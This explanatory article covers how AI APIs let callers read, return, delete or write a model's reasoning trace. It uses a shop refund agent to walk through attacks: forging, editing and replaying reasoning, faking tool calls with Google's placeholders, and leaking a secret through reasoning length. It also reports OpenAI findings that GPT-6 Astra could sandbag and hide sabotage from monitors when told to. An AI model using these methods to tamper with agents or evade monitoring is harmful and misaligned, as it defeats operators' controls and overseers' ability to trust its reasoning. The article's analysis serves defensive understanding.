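# API rules on who may write into a model's reasoning

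## How reasoning passes through an API, and what can be done to it

A reasoning model is a large language model that generates working text, called a reasoning trace (also "chain of thought" or "thinking"), before it answers. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results, then uses this work in its answer. Most software reaches such models through an API, which lets a program send requests to the company that runs the model and receive responses. A request often contains the whole conversation so far, including reasoning from earlier responses. Providers have therefore had to decide who may read the trace, who may send it back, and whether anyone but the model may write in it.

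AI providers have different rules on who may write into a model's reasoning. OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning of its hosted models from developers. Anthropic checks that returned reasoning came from its own models, and its recent models don't accept requests in which the caller has written the start of the model's turn. Google checks returned reasoning less strictly. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can change every word of its reasoning. These rules affect developers who want to guide a model's reasoning and attackers who want to tamper with it, and both rely on the same mechanics.

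### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and produces tokens, short pieces of text that software encodes as numbers. Every such model, including those trained for chat, continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates*. A programmer sees a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. Software uses a chat template to turn that list into one sequence for the model, adding control tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Templates vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different control tokens, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

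For many models, the template also adds a marker at the end to open the assistant's message. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

Reasoning is part of this same sequence. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, gives each assistant message a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "final" for the answer and "commentary" for most tool calls. If the user asks for 2 + 2, the model first notes in the analysis channel that this is simple arithmetic, then writes the sum in the final channel. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that reasoning traces "really are just text". A parser outside the model routes whatever follows the analysis marker into a separate stream. Software can also switch reasoning off by inserting text. DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's models, writes the marker that closes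 the reasoning, and the model goes straight to its answer.

A model's only record of its earlier thinking is the tokens in its context. It continues from whatever text is between the reasoning markers, regardless of who wrote it. A model may respond differently to a passage that doesn't read like its own writing, but the text is its only evidence of who wrote it.

### The parties

The provider runs the model and the API. The operator is the developer or company that builds a product on the model and sets its instructions. The end user types into that product. The model also reads outside content, such as web pages, emails and files, as it works, and the people who wrote that content may not know that the product exists.

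OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank five message roles when instructions conflict: system first, then developer (where the operator's instructions go), user, assistant and tool. A web page returned by a search tool therefore has the least authority, and reasoning ranks just above it because it is the assistant's text.

The running example is an invented online shop with a customer-service agent built on a reasoning model. The shop is the operator, and its instructions allow the agent to refund up to 50 dollars and send larger refunds to staff. The agent has two tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund. Tools are functions that the shop's software runs when the model requests them. The refund tool does not enforce the limit, so only the model's judgement prevents a larger refund.

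### A tool call, step by step

A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back.

1. The shop's software sends the provider a request with the instructions, the descriptions of the two tools and the customer's message.
2. The model reasons that it needs the price of the order, and that it must then compare the price with the limit.
3. The model writes a tool call containing the order number and stops. The API returns the call together with a reasoning block, the unit in which an API hands over reasoning. Anthropic calls this a thinking block and OpenAI a reasoning item.
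4. The shop's software looks up the order and finds a price of 180 dollars.
5. The software sends a second request. It contains everything from the first, then the model's reasoning and tool call, then the result.
6. The model continues from the end of that sequence. It may reason again, and then it tells the customer that a colleague will take over the case.

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows the same round trip in code, using a question about the weather in Paris. The operator's program sends the model's message back unchanged and appends the temperature.

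The reasoning from step 2 has to be included again in step 5 because the model is partway through a response. *Thinking*, Anthropic's main guide to the feature, treats the whole loop as a single assistant turn, even though the tool result is sent in a message with the user's role. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks what 150 units at 50 dollars each come to, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. The model's first reasoning block contains a plan to do the multiplication and then check the database. In the version without reasoning between tool calls, the model receives 7,500 from the calculator and queries the database with no new reasoning. The plan for that second step exists only in the first block, so without that block the model would have only the question, its calculator call and the result.

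The model could often reconstruct the plan from those, and the measured loss is modest. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, when requests included the earlier reasoning. OpenAI does not say whether this means percentage points. The test dates from the time of o3 and o4-mini, which were released in 2025. Current agents make longer chains of tool calls, which leave more to reconstruct, so the figure is a weak guide to what they would lose.

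Keeping the reasoning matters less once the model has given its final answer. OpenAI advises developers who run gpt-oss to drop it at that point and to keep it only while a tool call is unfinished. OpenAI's hosted models before GPT-5.6 also left out reasoning from earlier turns by default. The GPT-5.6 models keep it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, and so do Anthropic's recent models. A trace can now affect a whole conversation instead of a single tool call, which gives anyone with access to it more time to alter it.

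### Who holds the conversation

Someone must store the conversation between step 3 and step 5, and OpenAI offers to do it. The operator then sends only the new material and the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI fetches the rest. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, or longer if the operator attaches them to a conversation object. The model still processes the full history, and OpenAI bills for all of it.

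The alternative is a stateless call, in which the provider stores no history and the operator sends the whole conversation each time. Some organisations need this because their data retention rules forbid storage at the provider. The provider then sends the reasoning to the operator, who stores it and returns it with the next call. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning before sending it, so the operator cannot read it. When the operator returns it, OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it.

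The two arrangements differ in what an operator can tamper with. An operator who holds only an identifier has no reasoning text to alter. In a stateless call, the caller sends the provider a transcript, which the provider must either trust or check. The provider trusts most of it. The caller can write anything in the user messages and tool results, and often in the model's earlier visible answers too. OpenAI's own sample code, for example, includes assistant messages that a programmer typed by hand. Hosted providers guard the reasoning much more closely.

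### Reading, returning, deleting and writing

An API can grant four permissions over a model's reasoning. Reading it means seeing the text of the trace. Returning it means sending a reasoning block back unchanged so that the model can continue from it. Deleting it means sending the conversation back without it. Writing it means making the model continue from reasoning text that it did not generate in that place, and permission to do this is called write access.

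A provider can grant any of these while withholding others. On many of Anthropic's models, for example, an operator can by default return reasoning but not read or write it. The API returns reasoning blocks with an empty text field and a signature, which contains the encrypted reasoning and lets Anthropic recognise it as its own model's output. When the operator sends a block back, the server restores the original reasoning from the signature, and the API ignores anything the operator has typed into the text field.

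A developer could also supply reasoning to a model without seeing any of the reasoning it produces. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* asks companies that host the gpt-oss models to give developers the raw trace, since developers have to pass it back during tool calls. The convention in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* lets a developer exclude the trace from responses, but the service should still accept earlier reasoning in a plain-text field on later turns. The convention includes no check that the model wrote the text in that field.

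End users cannot change a model's reasoning, even if a product shows them the full trace. OpenAI advises against showing users the raw gpt-oss trace, which may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's instructions, and recommends showing a summary instead.

Anthropic lets operators omit reasoning from earlier turns when no tools are involved, but they may not edit it. During a tool call, they must send back the complete reasoning blocks. On models with Anthropic's newer checks, removing one block from the middle of a conversation invalidates every later block. OpenAI is more lenient about deletion. On GPT-6.2 and later, if an operator rewrites an earlier tool result, the API discards the reasoning that follows it, but deleting whole items does not by itself have that effect.

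Deleting reasoning can still change what a model does. If someone removed the block in which the shop's agent compared 180 dollars with the limit, the remaining text would all be genuine, but the agent would have to make the comparison again from its instructions, and might not.

### Three ways to write

The shop wants the agent's reasoning to contain "check the limit first", while an attacker who wants $180 would rather it contain "the limit was waived". Either line could enter the reasoning in three ways.

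The caller can start new reasoning by supplying its opening words. This is a form of prefill, in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's turn and the model continues it. In Hugging Face's software, the template omits the marker that would end the last message, so the model continues from where the text stops. The opening words have to go in the reasoning field, which leaves the reasoning open, because text in the answer field closes it before the model generates anything. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks the model to explain 1 + 1, and the caller begins the model's reasoning with the remark that the user wants a simple addition. The shop could similarly begin its agent's reasoning with "check the limit first", and the model would most likely go on to the limit.

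The caller can edit earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent wrote, before looking up an order, that it must not refund more than 50 dollars. An attacker who can access the stored conversation changes this to "the limit was waived", and the model continues from the altered reasoning when it receives the tool result.

The caller can also insert into the history a block of reasoning that the model did not generate there. The block may be invented or genuine. Suppose a supervisor lifted the limit for a different customer last week, and the agent noted in its reasoning that the limit was waived. An attacker could then copy that block, unchanged, into today's conversation. Reusing a genuine, unaltered block outside its original place is called replay. Checking that the model wrote the block would not catch replay. Catching it requires binding, a check that the block belongs to this conversation, account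 or model.

All of this requires control over the request, which normally only the operator has. If a customer types that a manager has waived the limit, the claim enters the sequence between the markers for a user's message. If a courier's tracking page contains the same sentence, it enters in a tool result. The model may repeat the claim in its reasoning, and the attack may well succeed, but the model generated those words itself, so neither the customer nor the page's author had write access to the reasoning. To gain that access, an attacker must either get into the operator's systems, such as the database of past conversations, or exploit a careless design in which the shop's website keeps the history in the customer's browser and accepts whatever the browser sends back.

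Getting a line into the trace may be worth that trouble to an attacker. "The limit was waived" in a customer's message is a claim for the agent to assess, and the shop's instructions outrank it. In the agent's reasoning, the same words look like something the agent has already established. The shop needs write access less than the attacker does, since it can put "check the limit first" in its instructions, but it cannot be sure that the model will recall that line when deciding on the refund.

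## OpenAI: reasoning that developers cannot read

If the shop builds its agent on one of OpenAI's hosted models, it cannot read the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI documents no way to write into it. The shop can request a summary, and it receives either an identifier or an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which lets the model resume its reasoning later. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and the API reports how many each response used, which may range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

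### What the caller holds

Reasoning summaries are off by default, and some organisations must verify themselves with OpenAI before they can get them from its latest models. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary describes the model considering a brief mention of the city's history and art, then deciding to keep the answer short, and the answer is a single sentence.

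The identifier usually refers to the whole previous response, though OpenAI's guidance for o3 and o4-mini also let developers refer to a single reasoning item. In stateless calls, the reasoning item carries the encrypted copy in a field called `encrypted_content`. OpenAI now includes this field by default, but developers still had to request it under *Reasoning models*, a June 2026 version of the same guide. In July 2025, a developer reported in the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that the API would not return encrypted reasoning for stored responses, which left the developer with only an identifier.

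Sean Goedecke's blog post *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* argues that OpenAI designed the API to keep reasoning secret. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, expects developers to keep the whole conversation themselves, but they can't include reasoning they aren't allowed to see. The newer Responses API solves this problem by storing conversations, though Goedecke notes that the encrypted field also solves it for stateless calls. His account is consistent with OpenAI's later choice not to support tool calls in Chat Completions with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

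A caller might try to alter any of the following.

| Part of the conversation | Can the caller alter it? | Does the model see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of a stored response | Only by naming a different response | It continues from that other response and its history |
| `summary` | Yes | Undocumented, probably not |
| `encrypted_content` | The caller can damage, move or delete it, but cannot compose new reasoning in it | Undocumented for damaged text; for moved items it depends on OpenAI's checks |
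| `content` (plain reasoning text) | The caller can fill it in | Undocumented for hosted models |
| Visible assistant messages | Yes | Yes |

The summary is the field most likely to mislead a developer, since it looks like reasoning and anyone can edit it. In the forum thread *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, one member points out that the API requires the field on a returned item, but says that the model reads only the encrypted reasoning and that the caller may empty the summary. This is plausible, because OpenAI already has the full reasoning in the encrypted field and would gain little by also giving the model a shorter version. But the member doesn't speak for OpenAI and reports no test. If the claim is wrong, an attacker who can edit the shop's stored conversations could get "the limit was waived" to the model by writing it into a summary.

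The documentation has a larger gap about the plain-text field. *Class ResponseReasoningItem*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, lists the field as "Reasoning text content". Services that host gpt-oss accept earlier reasoning in such a field. OpenAI's hosted API returns no reasoning text, and OpenAI does not say what happens if a caller sends text in the field. If a hosted model read that text, the caller would have full write access to the model's reasoning.

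A quick experiment might not settle the question, because a request can succeed even when the API has discarded the reasoning. A participant in the forum thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?* raised this problem about moving encrypted items between accounts. OpenAI has since added a response field, `input_transformations`, that gives the reason the API removed each reasoning item. None of the five possible reasons covers text that the caller made up.

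The encrypted copy is harder to tamper with. Without OpenAI's key, the caller can't turn a chosen sentence into valid encrypted text. Changing characters at random would at best produce nonsense, and a server that verifies the string would detect the change. The API does verify some properties of the string, since it has an error message for encrypted content that "could not be verified". OpenAI does not document how the API handles a damaged string.

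The API also checks the order of items in at least some cases. Forum user Abs_Ben_Musa kept receiving the error that gives their post its title, *400 Item 'rs_xxx' of type 'reasoning' was provided without its required following item*. Where this check applies, a caller can't end a request with an old reasoning item and have the model continue from it.

The caller can write visible messages, including some that resemble working notes. OpenAI labels each assistant message as either commentary, an update partway through the work, or a final answer. Its sample code includes a hand-typed commentary message in which the assistant says it will inspect the logs before summarising the cause of a fault. The shop could insert a message in which its agent says it will check the refund limit. The model would read this as something it had told the customer, but the message would not be part of its reasoning.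 OpenAI gives no measurements of how strongly such a message affects the model's later reasoning.

### Encrypted reasoning and organisations

OpenAI now ties encrypted reasoning to the organisation that generated it. According to the November 2026 version of its guide, the API removes a reasoning item from another organisation, or from a different workspace under a different user. If an attacker uses a separate OpenAI account to get a model to reason that a limit was waived, then copies the encrypted item into the shop's conversation, the API will therefore remove it.

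The earlier evidence was mixed. In February 2026, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) published an incident report for LiteLLM, whose software can spread a developer's requests over several accounts. Follow-up requests failed whenever they reached an account outside the organisation that had produced the reasoning. In the forum thread *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent described the same error after hitting a rate limit and switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key. Another member answered that the session could continue only if the user deleted the reasoning items from the stored files.

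Replay tests that Green ran in May 2026 conflict with these reports. OpenAI's guides don't resolve the conflict. The June 2026 guide doesn't mention a check on organisations, and the current guide doesn't give a date for the check or state whether it always applied to every model and account type. The error reports and the tests may both have been accurate for the setups they describe.

The consequence of a mismatch also seems to have changed. LiteLLM's users got an error. OpenAI now says it removes the mismatched reasoning, so the request goes through and the model answers without it. A developer who doesn't check `input_transformations` may notice only that the agent has started losing context.

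OpenAI says it removes such items to guard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Starting with GPT-6.2, the API also removes reasoning if the end-user identifier changes or if someone has rewritten the conversation before it.

### Why OpenAI hid the trace

OpenAI decided to hide raw reasoning when it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It gave its reasons in two paragraphs of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). As an argument, they look roughly like this:

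1. If a hidden trace is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer, OpenAI can monitor it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
2. Monitoring requires the model to express its thoughts in unaltered form, so OpenAI cannot train the trace to comply with its policies or to suit users' preferences.
3. A trace without that training may contain unaligned text, which OpenAI does not want to put in front of users.
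4. Hiding the trace makes for a better user experience.
5. Hiding the trace protects OpenAI's competitive advantage.

OpenAI decided not to show raw traces to users. The points about monitoring, training and unaligned text depend on one another. A company that trained its model to write presentable traces could show them without embarrassment, but a monitor would then be reading text shaped by that training. OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage as factors, but it explained neither and did not say how much each factor weighed. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and, to make up for some of them, showed a summary and taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

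The programmer Simon Willison objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). Developers were paying for reasoning tokens they could not see, and he called it "a big step backwards" to have key details of how a complex prompt was evaluated hidden from him. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on its reasoning.

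The drawback he describes is real. If the shop's agent refunds the full 180 dollars for the coffee machine, it may have misread the price, forgotten the limit, or believed a customer who claimed that a manager had waived it. Each fault needs a different fix, but the visible conversation may be the same for all three. The trace would probably help the shop tell them apart.

A summary might also help. OpenAI's API reference recommends summaries for debugging, according to a quotation in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. But the shop can't compare the summary with the original, so it can't know whether the summary omits the sentence that matters. Summaries can also come back empty, as happened with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in the "concise" setting, according to the same thread. A forum member who investigated the complaint reproduced the fault.

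Willison was writing as a developer, but OpenAI's worry about unaligned text concerns the people who use a product. OpenAI later treated the two groups differently with gpt-oss, giving developers the raw trace and asking them not to show it to end users. It could in principle offer its hosted models on similar terms, although it would have trouble enforcing them, since anyone can open a developer account.

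The competitive advantage argument applies directly to developers, who could collect traces in bulk and train a rival model on them. Willison's reading of "competitive advantage" has held up well, since OpenAI now cites distillation in its guide. The justification for keeping reasoning secret from developers is therefore mostly commercial.

OpenAI could fairly reply that the commercial and safety reasons for hiding the trace are hard to separate. Paying customers who read raw traces would complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and each complaint would be a reason to train the model not to produce them. Hiding the trace even from developers removes some of that pressure. This is a decent argument, but OpenAI did not make it in 2024.

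OpenAI could not so easily reply that developers lose little because traces are an unreliable guide to what the model is doing. Its plan to monitor the model depends on traces being informative. If OpenAI can use a trace to detect manipulation, the shop could also use one to detect that the model misread a refund limit. Willison's objection doesn't refute the decision, but it identifies developers as the people who lose by it.

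### From hiding to a ban on writing

The 2024 argument concerns who may see the reasoning trace. It does not show that callers should be barred from writing in it, because OpenAI could accept their text and still hide the trace.

Suppose the shop could start its agent's reasoning with "check the limit first" but got back only the final answer. Nobody outside OpenAI would see unaligned text, and the user's experience would be the same, or better if the opening helped. OpenAI also wouldn't have trained the reasoning to follow any policy, because text in a request doesn't change the model's parameters and OpenAI says it doesn't train on API data without explicit consent.

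Protecting its competitive advantage gives OpenAI a reason to restrict the replay of encrypted reasoning, but not to reject a sentence that the shop wrote itself, which reveals none of OpenAI's reasoning. Replay might reveal it, because someone could take an encrypted item from a strong model, pass it to a model that is easier to persuade, and ask that model to repeat the reasoning. This may be why the API removes reasoning when a developer moves a conversation to a less capable model but can keep it for a more capable one in the same family. OpenAI lists this rule among its safeguards against distillation but doesn't describe the attack.

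A ban on writing needs another premise:

6. Text that outsiders can insert is poor evidence of what the model was thinking.

Suppose a monitor, which may be a person or another model, finds "the limit was waived, so I can refund 180 dollars" in the agent's trace. If only the model can write there, it has either invented the waiver or believed someone's false claim, and OpenAI can investigate which. If callers can also write there, one of them may have inserted the sentence, so it is much weaker evidence about the model. An abusive caller seeking help with a break-in could start the reasoning with a note that the user is an authorised tester, and the trace would then look as if the model had checked and found nothing wrong.

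OpenAI did not state this premise in 2024, and its current guide does not state it either, giving distillation as the reason for its checks. But the premise follows naturally from the case for monitoring, which otherwise gives no reason to stop callers from writing into the model's reasoning.

A weakness in the premise is that OpenAI could identify inserted text, because it arrives in the caller's request. OpenAI could solve the problem of authorship by labelling this text and having the monitor judge only what the model adds. Even in stateless calls, it could treat encrypted items as its own model's work and everything else as the caller's.

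Labeling text that a developer writes into the reasoning would not stop it from influencing the model. A model that continues from "the limit was waived" will tend to reason in line with it, and the monitor can't see what the model would have concluded otherwise. But false claims in a customer's message or a tool result also influence the model, and OpenAI permits those. To justify banning developer-written text in the reasoning rather than labeling it, OpenAI would need evidence that a sentence sways the model more there than elsewhere in the conversation.

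### When the trace reveals less

All of this depends on the trace being worth monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was lower than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. These results come largely from such tests. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

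The 2024 argument assumed that traces are faithful and legible. These findings weaken that assumption, and with it the safety case for hiding the trace, but the commercial case has not changed. Monitoring still has some use, and OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. The trend may also be continuing. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

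The effect on the ban on writing is more complicated, because a model that can control its reasoning can also alter it on request. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI found it reassuring that models could not do this. It has since tested Astra on more than 13,000 tasks that measure such control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as told only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time.

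A caller who wants to shape Astra's trace can therefore often do so by asking, without write access, so the ban prevents less than it did with GPT-5.5 Thinking. The ban still has some value, because following an instruction about how to reason is probably less serious than accepting a forged conclusion as one's own. The instruction also stays in the caller's message, where a monitor that reads the whole conversation can find it and discount the reasoning accordingly. The monitor would have no such warning about a forged sentence in the trace unless OpenAI labelled it.

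## Anthropic and Google: checking that returned reasoning is genuine

Anthropic and Google also give callers an encrypted copy of the reasoning to store and send back. Both explain in more detail than OpenAI what a caller must return and which mistakes cause an error. Anthropic's check is mainly meant to confirm that its own model wrote the reasoning, while Google's mainly detects when a caller has lost the encrypted copy.

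### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption lets a company hand data to someone who can neither read it nor change it unnoticed. The server encrypts the text with a secret key, then uses the key to compute a short check value, called a tag, from the encrypted text. When a caller returns the text, the server computes the tag again, and if anyone has changed even one character, the two tags won't match. An attacker also can't substitute their own encrypted text, such as "the limit was waived", because without the key they can't compute a tag that the server would accept.

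The best outside evidence that providers use this method comes from Matthew Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Green, a cryptographer, spent a weekend testing the reasoning blocks of Anthropic and OpenAI. The encrypted string was longer when there was more reasoning, and every change he made to it produced an error. He also couldn't move an encrypted field from one of Anthropic's blocks into another.

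Anthropic calls the field "signature", which is slightly misleading. Anyone with the published key can verify a true digital signature, and Green found no sign of such a signature in the block. Anthropic doesn't need one, since only its own servers have to check the block.

Green thought the 12-byte values in Anthropic's blocks, which suggest encryption with GCM or ChaCha, were probably a bit too short. Both of these common schemes need a fresh value for each message, because a repeat under the same key can help an attacker forge messages. If a server picks 12-byte values at random, the chance of a repeat among n messages is roughly n² / 2^97, or about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion messages. An attacker would also have to obtain both matching blocks, so the practical risk looks small.

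Encryption hides the text of the reasoning but not its length. Green used this to extract a secret from an application's instructions. He asked a model to do a simple calculation if one bit of the secret was 0 and compute a long checksum if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. In 80 trials, ten for each bit of a one-byte secret, the length of the reasoning reflected the value of the bit. Response time varied in much the same way, so a customer using the shop's chat window could try the same attack by timing the replies. Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications. That may be right for most products, but the shop would be unwise to put a supervisor's override code in its agent's instructions.

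### What the model gets back from Anthropic's blocks

The signature holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, while the readable text in Anthropic's thinking blocks is at most a summary. Anthropic has a different model write it, and the model doing the reasoning never receives it. A setting called `display` controls what the caller can read:

- `summarized` returns the summary. Older models do this by default, up to and including version 4.6 of Opus and Sonnet.
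- `omitted` returns an empty text field, which is what newer models do by default.
- `updates`, which is still in beta, leaves the reasoning empty but returns short progress notes that some models write between tool calls.

No setting returns the raw trace, and the caller pays for the full reasoning with every setting. A caller might try to get the trace by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. On several recent models, Anthropic may refuse such a request, and the API then reports the refusal category as `reasoning_extraction`.

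The API rebuilds the reasoning from the signature, so it ignores anything the shop types into the empty field of an omitted block. A developer who doesn't know this might add "check the limit first", see no change in the agent's behaviour and conclude that the hint doesn't work, although the model never received it.

Progress notes follow the same rule. The shop's staff might see a line such as "Found the order, now checking the refund limit", which summarizes a longer note the model wrote. When the shop returns the block, the model gets the full note.

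If someone instead edits a summary that the API did return, the API rejects the request with the error that thinking blocks in the latest assistant message "cannot be modified", according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if someone edits a summary from earlier in the conversation. The edit probably makes no difference to the model, which would still get its reasoning from the signature.

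### Which blocks the caller must return

Anthropic's API requires callers to return earlier thinking blocks only during a tool-use turn. Across turns, Anthropic recommends returning all of them. Outside tool use, the caller may omit earlier reasoning, but not a block between two blocks that it keeps. On some older models, omitting reasoning from earlier turns makes no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, keeps only the current turn's reasoning, and the API strips anything older that the caller sends.

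Anthropic applies a stricter rule to the latest assistant message. The model may produce several thinking blocks in a row, and the caller must return them exactly as generated, without editing, reordering or dropping any.

Anthropic's older models use a manual mode in which, if thinking is on, the last assistant turn must begin with a thinking block, so the API would detect that someone had dropped all the blocks. Newer models use an adaptive mode, in which the model decides whether a request needs reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't require any turn to begin with a thinking block. A server that stores no history then can't easily distinguish a turn without reasoning from a turn whose reasoning someone removed. Anthropic recommends stripping every thinking block as one way to recover when a conversation fails its newer checks. Developers are still required to return reasoning during a tool call,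 but on these models Anthropic seems to rely partly on trusting them to do so.

### Redacted blocks and false alarms

If Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning, the API may withhold even the summary and return a `redacted_thinking` block, which has an encrypted `data` field and no readable text. The caller must return this block unchanged, like any other thinking block. The server can still decrypt it, so Claude can continue without losing context, according to the Amazon Web Services guide *Thinking encryption*.

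AWS also says that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces redacted blocks and that Claude 4 models don't. Anthropic's current guide has no such restriction, so developers would be safer to expect redacted blocks from any Claude model.

Redacted blocks cause trouble for honest developers because they have their own type. A program that keeps only blocks of type `thinking` will silently drop them, and the next request may fail. Anthropic lists this mistake as one of the most common causes of the "cannot be modified" error, along with rebuilding the assistant's message instead of sending back the original.

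The check can also go wrong on Anthropic's side. On 23 January 2026, developers began getting "invalid signature" errors. Each platform offering Claude worked on its own, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised developers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's own API and the Amazon and Google platforms. Anthropic fixed the problem within hours, but warned that some responses from that night might still cause errors if sent to a different platform.

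### Google's thought signatures

Google's equivalent is the thought signature, an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning. In the API that Google's *Thought signatures* describes, the signature doesn't come in a reasoning block of its own. Google attaches it to a part of the model's visible response, such as some text or a function call, which is Google's term for a tool call. The rules for Gemini 3 models are:

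| Part of the response | Does it have a signature? | If the caller leaves the signature out |
|---|---|---|
| A single function call | Yes | Error during the current turn |
| The first of several parallel function calls | Yes | Error during the current turn |
| The other parallel calls in that response | No | Nothing to return |
| Each function call in a sequence of steps | Yes | Error during the current turn |
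| The last part of a response without function calls | Yes, if the model generated a thought | No error, but quality may fall |

The current turn begins with the most recent user message that contains ordinary content, such as text. A message that only delivers the result of a function call doesn't start a new turn. Suppose the shop's agent runs on Gemini 3, looks up an order and then issues a refund. When the shop sends the result of the refund call, it has to include the signatures from both calls. If the customer then asks about delivery times, a new turn begins, and the API no longer checks either signature.

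Google doesn't explain why it checks only the current turn, but a second guide with the same title, written for cloud customers, suggests a reason. There Google compares the signature to a "save state", which lets the model resume its reasoning when a function's result arrives. After the final answer, the model has no reasoning left to resume.

The same logic would explain why Google doesn't require signatures for text, since a response that ends in text usually completes the turn. Google still recommends returning the signature, especially for complex instructions and long agent tasks.

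Google says it made the checks stricter in Gemini 3 because signatures improve function-calling performance. Signatures were optional for Gemini 2.5 models, and Gemini 3 Pro Image, which generates pictures, still doesn't return an error if one is missing.

If the model makes two calls at once, the caller must send both calls and then both results. Google rejects a request that alternates between calls and results. When the API streams a response, the signature may arrive in a part with no text, and a careless program might discard that part as empty. Callers also must not merge a part that has a signature with one that doesn't.

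### Google's documented way around the check

Google publishes two fixed placeholder values that a caller can send instead of a signature, which make the API skip validation for that function call. They are meant for conversations that began on another company's model, which can't have Gemini signatures, and for functions that the caller's program ran without involving the model. Google strongly discourages other uses, and its guide for cloud customers calls the placeholder a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

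The check makes much more sense as protection against bugs than as a way to stop callers from inventing function calls, because a company with that goal would not publish a way to invent them. If a developer's program accidentally drops the signatures, the agent performs slightly worse, and the developer may not notice for weeks. An error message reveals the problem on the first request.

A caller who uses the placeholder can add a function call that Gemini never made but can't supply the reasoning behind it, because the placeholder contains none. Encryption still protects the model's reasoning. So Google's design is looser than Anthropic's mainly in its purpose and in what Google documents. Anthropic says it uses signatures to verify that Claude generated the blocks, and lists separate errors for damaged signatures and edited text. Google documents an error for a missing signature but doesn't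 say how the API responds to an altered one.

### Newer Google interfaces and xAI

Google's *Migrating to the Interactions API* recommends a newer interface for all new projects, although the older one remains available. With the newer interface, Google stores the conversation and handles the signatures by default. In stateless calls, the caller gets the reasoning as separate "thought" steps, each with a signature and sometimes a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* tells these callers to resend every thought step unmodified, even after switching to another Gemini model. As written, this rule is stricter than the older one, which covers only function calls in the current turn. However, Google doesn't say what happens to callers who break the newer rule, and its guide to the newer interface doesn't mention placeholders.

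The rules for Gemini 4 are less clear, since Google wrote its detailed rules for Gemini 3. Google's *העמקה*, the Hebrew edition of its cloud guide to thinking, lists Gemini 4 Argon as a supported model but gives no separate signature rules for it. The guide requires signatures in multi-turn conversations at the "minimal" thinking level, which Gemini 4 doesn't offer. Google has probably kept the Gemini 3 rules, but a developer would need to test this.

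xAI follows a similar pattern with Grok 4.7, which returns encrypted reasoning with every response in its Responses API, and xAI's *Reasoning* asks developers to pass it back unchanged. It also offers readable summaries.

### Forging, editing and deleting a thought

Suppose an attacker has got into the shop's database of conversations. The agent has just looked up the broken coffee machine, and its reasoning includes a note that it can't refund more than 50 dollars. The shop's software is about to send the conversation back with the machine's price, 180 dollars. The attacker can change anything in the stored conversation before the software sends it.

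The attacker first tries to forge a thought on Anthropic's API by adding a thinking block with the text "the limit was waived" and a made-up signature. The API rejects the request because the signature doesn't verify, and an empty signature fails too. The attacker could put their own text beside a real signature copied from another block, but the server would read the reasoning from the signature, not the text. If the API accepted the block at all, the attacker would only have replayed the model's original reasoning.

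Google's API has no documented field where the attacker could write plain reasoning. They could use a placeholder to add an invented function call, such as the agent asking a supervisor to waive the limit, together with a result saying yes. In an earlier turn, they wouldn't need the placeholder. This false evidence may be enough to get the refund, but the model would still have to draw its own conclusion. Anthropic's signature doesn't cover tool calls either, so the same trick could work there unless Anthropic's checks on the surrounding conversation catch it.

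The attacker could also write the lie into the agent's visible text. Google's example of a text part with an optional signature begins with a statement that the model needs to calculate a risk and will think step by step. This closely resembles reasoning, but Google doesn't enforce validation of it. An attacker could probably change such a passage to "I have confirmed that the limit was waived", remove the signature and get no error. The model would then treat the sentence as something it had told the customer.

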